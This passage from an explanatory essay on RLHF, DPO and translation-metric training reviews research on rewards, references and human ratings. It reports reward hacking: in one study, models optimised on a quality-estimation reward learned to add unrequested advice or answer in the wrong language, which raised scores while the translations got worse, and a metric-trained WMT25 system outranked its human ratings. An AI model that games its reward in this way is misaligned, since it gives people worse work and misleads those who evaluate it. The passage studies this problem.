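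The policies in most of these experiments had 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Tang and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with models of up to 11 billion parameters, and the gap narrowed but did not close.

### Checking is easier than writing

In online training, the reward model is trained only on the fixed comparisons, so its scores for new outputs can't contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons did. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF nevertheless does better in practice than DPO, which has the same optimum in theory.

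The researchers first confirmed that training on a model's own judged outputs works better. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same starting model, human comparisons and DPO procedure for both methods. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate, the share of comparisons it won, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. Extra training steps did not explain the difference, and neither did the number of self-written summaries, since nearly tripling them hardly helped.

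They favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognize than to write. They illustrate this with a maze. Checking a route only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn the simple rule for checking, and reinforcement learning can then search for outputs that satisfy it. DPO has to learn how to write a good summary directly from the comparisons.

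Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that the checking rule is fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the online advantage would vanish if checking were as hard as writing. The advantage shrank to about one point when they asked for two-word summaries, and it disappeared when they replaced the preferences with a ROUGE score. Checking a summary by ROUGE requires the human reference, and anyone who has the reference can copy it, so checking is no easier than writing.

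These tests leave room for other explanations. Errors can't build up in a two-word summary, so we would expect the same result if exposure bias were the cause. The ROUGE test avoids this problem because its summaries were of normal length. But a reward model that was never given the reference for a post can provide little information about that reference, so the lack of improvement may be weaker evidence than it looks. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others. They are sceptical of the exposure bias argument because a language model can't take back a word once it has written it. That objection seems weaker for recent reasoning models, which write out long workings and can correct an earlier step before they answer.

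This finding is also about what a model can learn from a limited number of comparisons. The more familiar claim is that people can recognize a backflip or a natural sentence without being able to produce or define one. Both claims are often true, but one can be true without the other. A professional translator can write a good translation as well as recognize one, and a reward model may still learn more easily from her judgments. Some things are also no easier to check than to write. A rater who doesn't know someone's date of birth has to look it up to judge an answer, and could then write the answer herself.

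### A thousand good examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for using good examples. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Most of the answers came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote many of the others themselves. They asked people to compare the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. LIMA's answer was at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%. Zhou and colleagues propose the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gains almost all of its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use.

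LIMA shows that good examples can go a long way, but it is not a fair test of examples against feedback, because the systems it competed with were built on different pretrained models. It also relied on human judgment more than the summary suggests. The Stack Exchange answers were ones that readers had voted up. And the researchers chose the final version of the model by hand, with the help of 50 trial prompts, because they couldn't trust the usual measure. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out text while its answers got better. (This also supports the complaint that word-by-word prediction is a poor guide to the quality of a whole answer.)

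LIMA also doesn't support simply adding more examples. In tests with a smaller model, using 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement, while filtering them for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Zhou and colleagues admit that good examples take a lot of mental effort to write, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could still produce a weak answer.

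Later work suggests the hypothesis holds better for style than for skill. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned a newer Llama model on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 task-specific examples. The task-specific examples worked much better for mathematics and multi-step questions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning may not be as superficial as earlier studies of chat models implied.

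Researchers can also turn judgments into examples. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, had InstructGPT summarize 100 Reddit posts and wrote a comment on each summary. InstructGPT then wrote 20 revisions in response to each comment, a program picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions, without reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting summaries to ones by Reddit users 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the unrevised summaries instead, people preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' 44% of the time. The test used only 100 posts, so that difference is suggestive at best, although people also preferred the summaries from the model trained on revisions in 57% of direct comparisons between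 the two models.

The comments seem to have affected the revisions. About 72% of the chosen revisions incorporated at least one point from the comment, compared with 15% when InstructGPT revised without seeing it. But only the largest models could use comments. On the simple task of deleting specified words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.7%. Smaller models have probably become much better at using comments since 2022.

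### Beyond the examples

A model that imitated its examples perfectly would be about as good as they are. Selecting the best of the model's own answers can make it better than that. If one in ten of its answers is excellent, a batch of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one, and training can then make such answers normal. But if the model never writes an excellent answer, there is none to select, and standard methods make no progress, according to a proof cited in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

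Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only draws out what a model learned in pretraining. Most of the research is on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answers. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes between expanding a model's capability, so that it can solve a problem it could not have solved before in any number of attempts, and improving its efficiency, so that it more reliably solves what it could already solve sometimes.

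Much of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding answers it could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that setting the first two tokens of an answer can bring a pretrained model close to its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that an opening such as "Alright" gives Alibaba's Qwen3 much of the gain from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can even reduce the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026)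 describes earlier findings that models often did better on their first attempt after reinforcement learning but, given many attempts, solved no more problems than before and sometimes fewer.

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model more efficient. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports that a much longer training run raised a model's accuracy from 30% to 41%, and counts this as a modest improvement in reasoning itself. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models build new abilities by getting better at the parts of a problem. This is plausible because small errors at each step add up. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, but at 95% per step it will succeed about 60% of the time. That seems like more than a gain in efficiency,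 even though the model could in principle have solved the problem before. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the limit depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training.

Examples have the advantage that they can contain things the model would never have written. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that training on a stronger model's output extended the range of problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not.

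It is hard to say how much of this carries over from mathematics to human feedback. Selection seems well suited to making wording more natural, since a model pretrained on a vast amount of native prose can already write "It's pouring" and only has to do so more often. It seems less suited to supplying missing facts, because a rater who rejects a wrong date of birth doesn't give the model the right one.

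### When judging is worth the cost

Judging a model's own outputs makes the most sense when the model can already write good answers but seldom does, and when telling good answers from bad is easier than writing them. If good answers are already common, fine-tuning on examples does about as well and takes less effort. If the model never produces good answers, it needs examples from people or a stronger model before judging can help.

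The experiments give stronger evidence that online training works than for any one explanation of why it works. Exposure bias probably has a small effect on familiar inputs and a more serious one on unfamiliar inputs. Rejected answers are useful mainly when they differ clearly from the preferred ones. Judging a whole text improves on word-by-word prediction only if the judge notices the errors that matter, and a judge is more likely to notice an awkward phrase than a fluent mistranslation.

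## What happens when machine translations are scored against a professional's version?

If a professional translates "Il pleut des cordes" as "It is raining hard", a program can score any machine translation of the sentence by comparing it with hers. AWS's example starts with this step, and developers have used such scores both to measure translation systems and to train them. The method takes little human work, because the professional translates each sentence once and the program can score any number of machine versions. But the score depends heavily on what the program counts.

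### Counting shared words

The simplest programs count the words a translation shares with the professional's version. "It is raining ropes" shares three of its four words, and so does "It is raining heavily". "It's pouring" shares none, if the program treats "It's" as one word. The wrong translation therefore scores the same as a right one, and the most idiomatic of the three scores zero.

BLEU, which dates from 2002, also looks at word order. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe it as the precision of word sequences, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Precision here means the share of the machine's sequences that also occur in the reference translation. "It is raining ropes" matches on three of its four single words, two of its three pairs and one of its two triples. BLEU takes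 the geometric mean of these shares, which is (3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2)^(1/3), or 0.63. "It is raining heavily" has exactly the same matches and the same score. (Full BLEU includes sequences of four words, and on this sentence it would give all three translations zero. Researchers normally pool the matches over a whole test set.)

Edit distance measures how much one text must change to become the other. Translation edit rate, or TER, counts the words to insert, delete, replace or move, and divides by the length of the reference. Turning either "ropes" or "heavily" into "hard" takes one edit, divided by four words, while "It's pouring" needs a complete rewrite. A third method, chrF, counts shared sequences of letters instead of words.

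| Score | It is raining ropes | It is raining heavily | It's pouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| BLEU, sequences of up to three words | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
| TER (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| chrF, out of 100 | 67 | 73 | 13 |

Only chrF scores "heavily" higher than "ropes", and mainly because "heavily" and "hard" both begin with an h. None of these methods uses the French sentence.

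The scores are less arbitrary on a large test set, where a good system will probably share more words with the professionals' translations than a bad one. Small differences in score still mean little. Lavie and colleagues calculated that one system must lead by about 3 BLEU points (out of 100) before we can be 80% confident that human raters would also find a significant difference.

### Learning from earlier ratings

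Newer metrics learn from people's ratings of earlier translations. COMET-22 converts the source, the machine translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their content, and uses these to predict how a person would rate the translation. It learned largely from ratings collected between 2017 and 2019 at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a large public comparison of systems. MetricX-25 is a version of Google's Gemma 3 12B language model trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. Some of those ratings are overall scores, and others come from the MQM scheme, in which raters mark individual errors.

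A metric of this kind could give "It's pouring" full credit, because it takes the source into account and doesn't need matching words. It is also nearly a reward model, since it learned to predict people's judgments. Comparing with a reference and using human feedback therefore overlap. Developers who train a translation system to score well on COMET are using human feedback, although people gave that feedback years ago on other systems' translations.

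### Training on the score

In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), Shen and colleagues trained a model to raise the average score of its own translations. RLHF works the same way, except that its scores come from a reward model instead of a comparison with the reference. Ranzato and colleagues had the same aim in the whole-text scoring experiments described earlier, and Wang and Sennrich used minimum risk training for their German medical translations.

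In the rain example, the starting model writes "ropes" half the time, "heavily" 40% of the time and "It's pouring" 10% of the time. If the score is the share of matching words, the average is 0.675, and the only way to raise it is to stop writing "It's pouring". If the ratio between the other two translations stayed the same, training on the score would raise the share of "ropes", the mistranslation, from 50% to 56%.

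Real training data contains many sentences about rain, and professionals word them in different ways. Suppose half write "It is raining hard", a quarter "It is raining heavily" and a quarter "It's pouring". Averaged over these references, "It is raining heavily" scores 0.63, "It is raining ropes" 0.56 and "It's pouring" 0.25. The variety puts a correct translation first, but "It is raining ropes", which none of the professionals wrote, still scores more than twice as much as "It's pouring", which a quarter of them chose.

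In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues first trained Google's new system to imitate reference translations, then used reinforcement learning with a reward similar to BLEU. The second step raised BLEU scores without a matching gain in human ratings.

Researchers later disputed whether the reward was responsible for such gains. Choshen and colleagues argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) that training might simply make the model's most likely translations even more likely, which would raise the average score even if the reward carried no useful information. Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They tested a wider range of settings, including the transfer of a model to a new kind of text, and found evidence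 that the reward mattered, provided that the model tried enough different translations and the researchers scaled the rewards suitably. This fits the more recent finding that reinforcement learning mostly increases how often a model gives good answers it can already produce. Neither argument makes BLEU a better measure of translation, so the problem that Google found remains.

Learned metrics can also exaggerate how good a system is. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compared 60 systems, first with automatic scores and then, for the stronger ones, with human raters. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had been trained with GRPO on the learned metric XCOMET and on a language model's judgments. It came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, but human raters placed it lower in most pairs, for example between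 8th and 12th for English to Japanese. It was still a very good system, the best of the small open ones in ten language pairs, and training on metrics may well have improved it.

Training of this kind also makes the metrics less reliable. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric agreed with raters about which of two systems was better. COMET-22 scored 0.71, surprisingly lower than BLEU's 0.77. When they left out translation systems that might have been trained on metrics, COMET-22's score rose to 0.77 and BLEU's did not change. They warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

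### Treating the professional's version as the winner

A professional translation can also serve as one side of a comparison. In *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assumed that a good human translation is always better than the machine's, which gave them preference data without using raters. This approach is attractive for languages where qualified raters are scarce.

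The researchers took their professional translations mainly from books, reasoning that authors and literary translators write well and that books contain more complex language than most web pages. They matched English and Chinese editions by chapter and then by paragraph, which gave 60,000 training samples, and added 30,000 sentences from an existing collection. They used a third of this material for supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had received extra training on Chinese. For the rest, they had the fine-tuned model translate each passage, trained a reward model to prefer the professional's version, and then ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

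Bilingual people compared the RLHF model's translations with the fine-tuned model's. In one direction between English and Chinese, they preferred the RLHF translations 56% of the time and the fine-tuned ones 26% of the time on one test set. On the other test set the gain was small, with preferences of 38% and 32% and many ties.

The paper's examples suggest improvements in both naturalness and accuracy. Given "running a marathon was a piece of cake for her", the fine-tuned model wrote the Chinese for "as simple as eating cake". After RLHF, the model used a Chinese idiom that means the same thing but mentions a small dish of food instead of cake, so training solved the rain problem in this case. Accuracy improved in a sentence about aspirin, where the fine-tuned model dropped the words "the pharmaceutical compound acetylsalicylic acid" and the RLHF model kept them. But the researchers chose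 which examples to show, and the human comparisons recorded only an overall preference, so we can't tell how much each quality improved.

The method depends on two conditions. The first is a reward model well trained in the language. When Xu and colleagues started from the original Llama 2, which had been trained on much less Chinese, human judges preferred the fine-tuned model to the RLHF one. This is a little surprising, because the weaker model's translations differed more obviously from the professionals', so the pairs should have been easier to tell apart. A possible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that a reward model trained to separate human from machine text can succeed by using any difference between them, including differences unrelated to quality.

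The other condition is that the professional's version is better. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with United Nations documents, whose language is plainer and more formulaic. The human translation got a higher COMET score than the fine-tuned model's in only 50% of cases for French and 54% for Spanish. Discarding the half of the pairs with the smallest differences didn't help much. They then stopped assuming the human translation was better and used COMET scores to pick the winner of each pair.

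For French, the result depended on the judge. On sentences from WMT's 2023 test, COMET rated the RLHF model higher 54% of the time and the fine-tuned one higher 42% of the time, while GPT-4 favored the fine-tuned model by 51% to 43%. COMET had also been used to choose the training labels, so its result is weak evidence. For Chinese and Arabic, where the professional versions were more clearly superior, both judges rated the RLHF model higher. Training a model only on English-to-Chinese preferences also improved its French, according to both judges. This suggests that some of what it learned, perhaps a general tendency to translate less literally, applies to any language.

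*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), by a different group, does without the assumption from the start. Its researchers put the reference into a pool with GPT-4's translation and their own model's, and had metrics that don't use a reference score all three. The highest-scoring translation became the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example, so a professional's translation could end up as the one to avoid. Their training loss is close to DPO's:

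loss = −log σ(β log π(better) − β log π(worse)) − log π(better)

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) leaves out the starting model that DPO uses, which saves memory. It also adds a second term that rewards the model for making the preferred translation more probable, because DPO tends to make both translations less likely. Metrics still determine which translation is preferred, so their errors can carry over into training.

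### Is the professional's version still better?

WMT raters often score the human reference alongside the machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviewed the WMT campaigns that used MQM. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, two English-to-German references came 6th and 9th of 19 entries, the English-to-Spanish reference came 8th of 15, and the Japanese-to-Chinese reference came 2nd of 15.

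Between 19% and 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. Many were minor. Style and fluency errors, for instance, made up a large share and almost never counted as major.

The change between 2023 and 2024 is striking, but nine language pairs are too few to date it precisely. The languages, raters, guidelines and types of text also changed from year to year, and only English to German appears in all three years. Ranking first is also a demanding test, because the professional translation has to beat every one of a dozen or more systems. In two of the three 2024 pairs, most systems still ranked below the professional translation.

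In the broader 2025 campaign, Kocmi and colleagues had raters mark errors and, for most languages, score each passage from 0 to 100. Human references were in the top group in six of the 15 language pairs that had them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 of all 16 pairs, and in ten of those it matched or beat the human translation. The scores below come from six of the pairs and are comparable only within a row, since each pair had its own raters.

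| Language pair (WMT25) | Professional's translation | Best machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

These professional translations came from translation agencies and were not edited as a published novel or a sworn legal translation would be. The organisers had also deliberately picked difficult source texts. So the Russian result shows that Gemini beat one agency's work on one set of texts, not that it can beat the best human translators. This hardly matters for scoring machines, because the references usually come from agencies too. Current models are also much stronger than the ones in this test. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), in which experts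 re-rated WMT translations from 2024, also found machine translations more accurate than the human reference.

Counting errors may undervalue good human translators, because a translation with no mistakes can still be dull. One researcher with translation experience went back over English-to-Serbian translations of 40 documents and marked the passages that departed from the English wording, kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Such passages made up about 4% of the words in the human version, compared with 3.5% for Gemini and about 1% or less for most other systems. Gemini still did clearly better than the human on errors and overall score. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the highest share of these passages at 5.7%, but it also made a lot of grammatical mistakes. One person's markings are limited evidence, but they suggest that naturalness and freedom from error don't always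 go together.

In 2026, WMT changed its approach by encouraging translators to correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, and by planning no human reference for many language pairs (WMT, 2026). Raters compared translations with one another. The evaluation included 102,060 annotated items covering 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (2026). One of the 48 was a "pseudo-reference", a text assembled from machine translations to stand in for a professional's version.

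*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that an automatic judge gave machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and translations written by people from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The paper suggests that the corrected versions may be more polished, or that the judge may favour text that stays close to the structure of the source, as corrected machine translations tend to. Only human ratings can decide between these explanations. The second would be bad for naturalness, because a judge with that bias would mark down the freer choices that make a translation sound native.

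### When the reference is wrong

Errors in a reference translation can distort any score that relies on it. Kim and colleagues built their REBEAL benchmark to measure by how much. They kept each machine translation the same, damaged the reference in one of seven ways, and checked whether the score went up. It should fall or stay the same, since the translation is no closer to the source than before. The damage included typing errors, added sentences, reversed meanings and swapped names, such as "Pablo Picasso's painting" in place of "Vicente Siso's painting". The test used 705 English segments with German, Chinese and Korean translations.

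XCOMET and MetricX-24 worked fairly well with most kinds of damaged reference, but not with swapped names. The reference with swapped names produced a higher score than the correct one in 27% of segments with XCOMET and 23% with MetricX-24. These figures rose to 38% and 30% when the fewest names had changed, which is the realistic case because 87% of the real references that contained a name error contained exactly one. Swapped names also affected comparisons between nine translation systems, reversing the order of one to three of the 36 pairs under the two learned metrics and six to eight under chrF.

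Oddly, though, swapping names raised the chrF score in 98% of segments, by an average of 43 points out of 100. Changing a name in the reference should normally remove a few matching letters and lower the score slightly. GPT-5.5 wrote the versions with swapped names, and it may have changed other wording too, perhaps making it closer to machine translation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its rewrites may have their own style. This could also have inflated the figures for the learned metrics, so the safest conclusion is that the metrics are not sensitive enough to names, by an uncertain amount.

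They also tested naturally occurring errors by scoring one of the two German reference translations from 2024 against the other. They used only the 288 segments where the translation being scored had no marked errors. XCOMET gave these correct translations an average of 0.961 when the reference was also correct and 0.910 when it contained an error. But scores from a related metric that doesn't use the reference fell at least as much, from 0.963 to 0.895. Most of the decline therefore probably reflects harder sentences, which would be difficult for both translators and metrics.

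A metric that misses a wrong name in the reference seems likely to miss one in the translation too. Training a system on such a metric would do little to prevent mistakes like Gemini's "bamboo shoot".

### What a reference still adds

Metrics can now score a translation without a reference, which translation researchers call quality estimation. According to *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere tested its translation model this way, using GPT-5.6 Sol to score adequacy and fluency separately, which an overall similarity score can't do.

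A reference still helps a good automatic metric, but only modestly. Lavie and colleagues tested TASER, a metric built on OpenAI's o3 model, with and without references. Its agreement with raters on which system was better rose from 0.83 without references to 0.85 with them. A comparable measure for individual passages rose more, from 0.50 to 0.55. MetricX-25 also did better with references, by 0.05 on systems and 0.015 on passages. Kim and colleagues note that a professional's version can contain clues from the wider context that a single source sentence lacks, which may be part of the reason.

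How much a reference helps depends on its quality and on how heavily the metric relies on it. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where raters had ranked the reference alone in first place with pairs where they had ranked it low. In the second group, agreement with raters was about 0.15 lower for BLEU, chrF and similar metrics, but only 0.04 lower for COMET-22. WMT (2026) says that some references for its latest evaluation task are corrected machine output. Scores based on such references may also favour systems that resemble the one that produced the draft.

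References are probably most useful where the newer metrics are least reliable, in languages and dialects with little training data. In 2025, for example, many systems asked to translate English into Egyptian Arabic wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. For Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, Kocmi and colleagues didn't trust the learned metrics and used only a version of chrF, which compares letters and words with the professional's translation. That metric ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT second to last among the 18 machine systems that people later rated, and the raters put it last, with 1.7 out of 100.

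## Do ratings and corrections of translations improve later ones?

In the second step of AWS's example, people score a series of machine translations for quality. The raters only need to know both languages, and scoring a translation is much quicker than writing one. Corrections take more work, but companies that pay translators to fix machine output already have many of these corrections.

Ratings and corrections can both improve a model's later translations. How much they help depends on how reliable they are and whether they still fit the model that learns from them.

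### Stars, scores and choices

Researchers first tried the idea with simulated raters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) had a program score each translation, then distorted the scores to imitate human raters, who use coarse scales, contradict themselves and may be too strict or too generous. Their reinforcement learning method still improved the system's results on standard metrics.

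Ratings from real users were harder to learn from. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used feedback from the shopping site eBay, where users had given translations one to five stars. Training on the stars did not significantly improve the translations, but training on indirect feedback from a task in which people searched across languages did.

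In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) blame the trouble on unreliable star ratings, because similar methods had worked on simulated feedback for the same kind of text. There was no shortage of ratings, since they mention 148,000 of them for about 70,000 product titles.

A study of how to collect better feedback used 400 pairs of English translations of sentences from German TED talks. Sixteen students scored the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and fourteen students chose the better translation in each pair. The students agreed with one another about equally weakly on both tasks, although many people expect choosing to be easier. Agreement was 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for choices, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Adjusting for strict and generous raters raised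 the figure for scores to 0.28.

The students found it easier to score translations with obvious mistakes, such as overly literal wording, than translations that left something out. This comes from an informal look at where the students agreed, but it fits the idea that people notice unnatural wording more easily than missing content.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used it for reinforcement learning. The starting system had a BLEU score of 27.0 on TED talks. It reached 28.1 with the reward model trained on scores and 27.8 with the one trained on choices. Training on the 800 scored translations without a reward model raised it to 27.5.

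These gains are small, and the reward models were also trained on 90,000 other translations that a program had scored against references. Fine-tuning on existing translations of TED talks could add as much as 7 points, although that took about 153,000 sentence pairs. The experiment shows that a model can learn something from a few hundred fairly noisy ratings, but not that ratings can replace good examples.

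### Quality estimation as a reward model

Researchers have since collected far more ratings, mostly to evaluate translation systems. Quality estimation models learn from these ratings to score translations without a reference translation, and they can serve as reward models. Developers can then train translation systems on any text in the source language.

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried to improve two translation models with rejection sampling. Each model produced eight translations of every sentence and was trained on the one with the highest reward. In three of the four settings plotted for one reward model, the reward kept rising while the translations eventually got worse.

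For example, a correct English translation of a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky got a reward of 2.84. A version that added five pieces of advice, such as never drinking alone, got 5.60. A German version got 4.58, even though the task was to translate into English. Such outputs were rare at first, but each time one got the highest score, the model trained on it and became more likely to write others like it.

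The repair was simple. A program checked the language of each translation and compared its length with the source's. If the language was wrong or the length was far off, the translation got a penalty so large that the researchers would never select it for training. These are the average results for one of the models on translation between English and Ukrainian and between Ukrainian and Czech, according to two metrics that use a reference:

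| Training | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| With quality estimation as reward | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| With the penalty added | 79.3 | 65.9 |

Without the penalty, COMET scores rose slightly while BLEURT scores fell sharply. He and colleagues read the translations and found that many were in the wrong language. COMET is closely related to the quality estimation model that supplied the rewards, so it probably has some of the same weaknesses.

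Human judgments support the repaired method. Professional translators compared its output with that of the fine-tuned model and rated it better or equal in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and in 87.3% from Chinese to English. (These figures include ties, so they don't tell us how often it was better.)

The penalty catches only errors that a program can detect without understanding the text. A fluent English sentence of the right length passes both checks even if it names the wrong ingredient. He et al. acknowledge that invented content could still get high rewards.

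The method needed very little data. In the languages with fewer resources, training on about 10,000 untranslated sentences worked much better than continuing to fine-tune on up to 3 million extra sentence pairs from the web, perhaps because many of those pairs were of poor quality. But the method helped only pretrained models. A model trained from scratch on 80 million translated sentence pairs gained nothing. This fits the view that feedback mostly makes a model more likely to produce good translations it can already write.

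### Filtering, training and choosing

Developers can also use quality scores before and after training. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared these uses. They scored more than 40 million English–French sentence pairs and fine-tuned a model on only the best 300,000. Then they either ran reinforcement learning with the quality score as the reward, or used best-of-n selection, generating 100 translations of each sentence and keeping the one with the highest score.

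| Method, English to French | COMET-QE (the score used) | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all pairs | 5.3 | 66.2 | 31.49 |
| Fine-tuning on the best pairs | 13.5 | 68.1 | 35.62 |
| Best pairs, then reinforcement learning | 17.7 | 68.1 | 36.25 |
| Best pairs, then choosing from 100 | 39.1 | 66.2 | 29.99 |
| All three | 36.1 | 67.6 | 32.61 |

Most of the improvement on BLEURT and BLEU came from discarding bad examples, though this helped less for English to German. Reinforcement learning added a little. Choosing from 100 translations nearly tripled the quality score, but BLEURT and BLEU fell. A lower BLEU score alone might only mean freer wording, but since BLEURT fell too, at least some of the gain in the quality score was probably not real. Only human raters could confirm this.

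Choosing from 100 translations is also slow. It took about three hours on an English-to-German test of about 3,000 sentences, while the model trained with reinforcement learning took 5 minutes, after one-time training of almost five hours.

### Languages without any feedback

Feedback on translations into one language can improve translations into others. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues tested this in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (2024), using an NVIDIA model that translates English into 30 languages. They trained it further on only five of those languages: Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

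The researchers' method, Direct Quality Optimization, is an online version of direct preference optimization (DPO). The model wrote 65 translations for each of 8,000 sentences, and a quality estimation model called CometKiwi scored them. The researchers paired the best translation of each sentence with a randomly chosen worse one and ran DPO on the pairs. They did this for five rounds, using new translations from the updated model each time.

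Average BLEURT scores rose from 72.3 to 73.8 in the five languages and from 76.9 to 78.7 in the other 25. They also rose in the 11 languages unrelated to any of the five. Professional translators then marked errors in 100 passages each of Lithuanian and Japanese, neither among the five. They used MQM, with 5 penalty points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. The average penalty per passage fell from 6.4 to 5.0 in Lithuanian and from 6.3 to 5.2 in Japanese.

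Some of this is easy to explain, since a model that learns not to leave words out in German may also stop leaving them out in Lithuanian. But Uhlig and colleagues also found improvements specific to one language. Latvian respells foreign names and gives them Latvian endings, so George Clooney becomes Džordžs Klūnijs. The model did this only occasionally before training and almost every time afterward, though it had received no feedback on Latvian.

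The model must have learned the Latvian convention earlier, from translations that followed it inconsistently. Uhlig and colleagues suggest that good translations were more likely to follow it, so a general shift towards better translation also made the model follow it more often.

A model can get better at translating while getting worse at predicting its training text. After Direct Quality Optimization, a German model whose training data was available produced translations that scored higher, but its perplexity on the training text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, rose from 7.2 to 9.4. The model improved by departing from its training examples, many of which came from the web and were flawed.

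### Scores for single words

A single score for a passage doesn't show which words are wrong. Two translations may both get 70 out of 100, one for several small slips and the other for one error that obscures the meaning. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2026), Ramos, Almeida and colleagues therefore gave a reward for each token. The XCOMET metric marked each error and its severity. A correct token earned 8 points, a token in a minor error 4, one in a major error 2 and one in a critical error 1.

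The choice of reward values affected the results. The researchers also tried the usual MQM penalties, which run from 0 for a correct token to −25 for a critical error. With these, an English-to-French model scored 74.3 on BLEURT, no better than the 74.4 it scored after fine-tuning alone. With the gentler scale, it scored 75.6. The researchers think abrupt jumps in the reward make training unstable.

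Human raters saw a benefit from word-level rewards mainly in longer texts. Two professional translators scored translations of 200 fairly short passages from WMT's 2018 test. One gave the method with word-level rewards 66.9 out of 100 and the method with one reward per translation 66.8, while the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. Both methods beat fine-tuning, but neither was clearly better than the other. On material from 2024, which included short paragraphs, word-level rewards averaged 82.6, a lead of 2.3 points. This makes sense, because a single score has to cover more errors in a long text.

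When rewards are assigned to individual words, a translation that leaves out "not" has no token to receive the lower reward, unless the metric marks a neighbouring word instead. Word-level rewards may therefore be better at correcting bad wording than at restoring missing content.

### When the reward model falls behind

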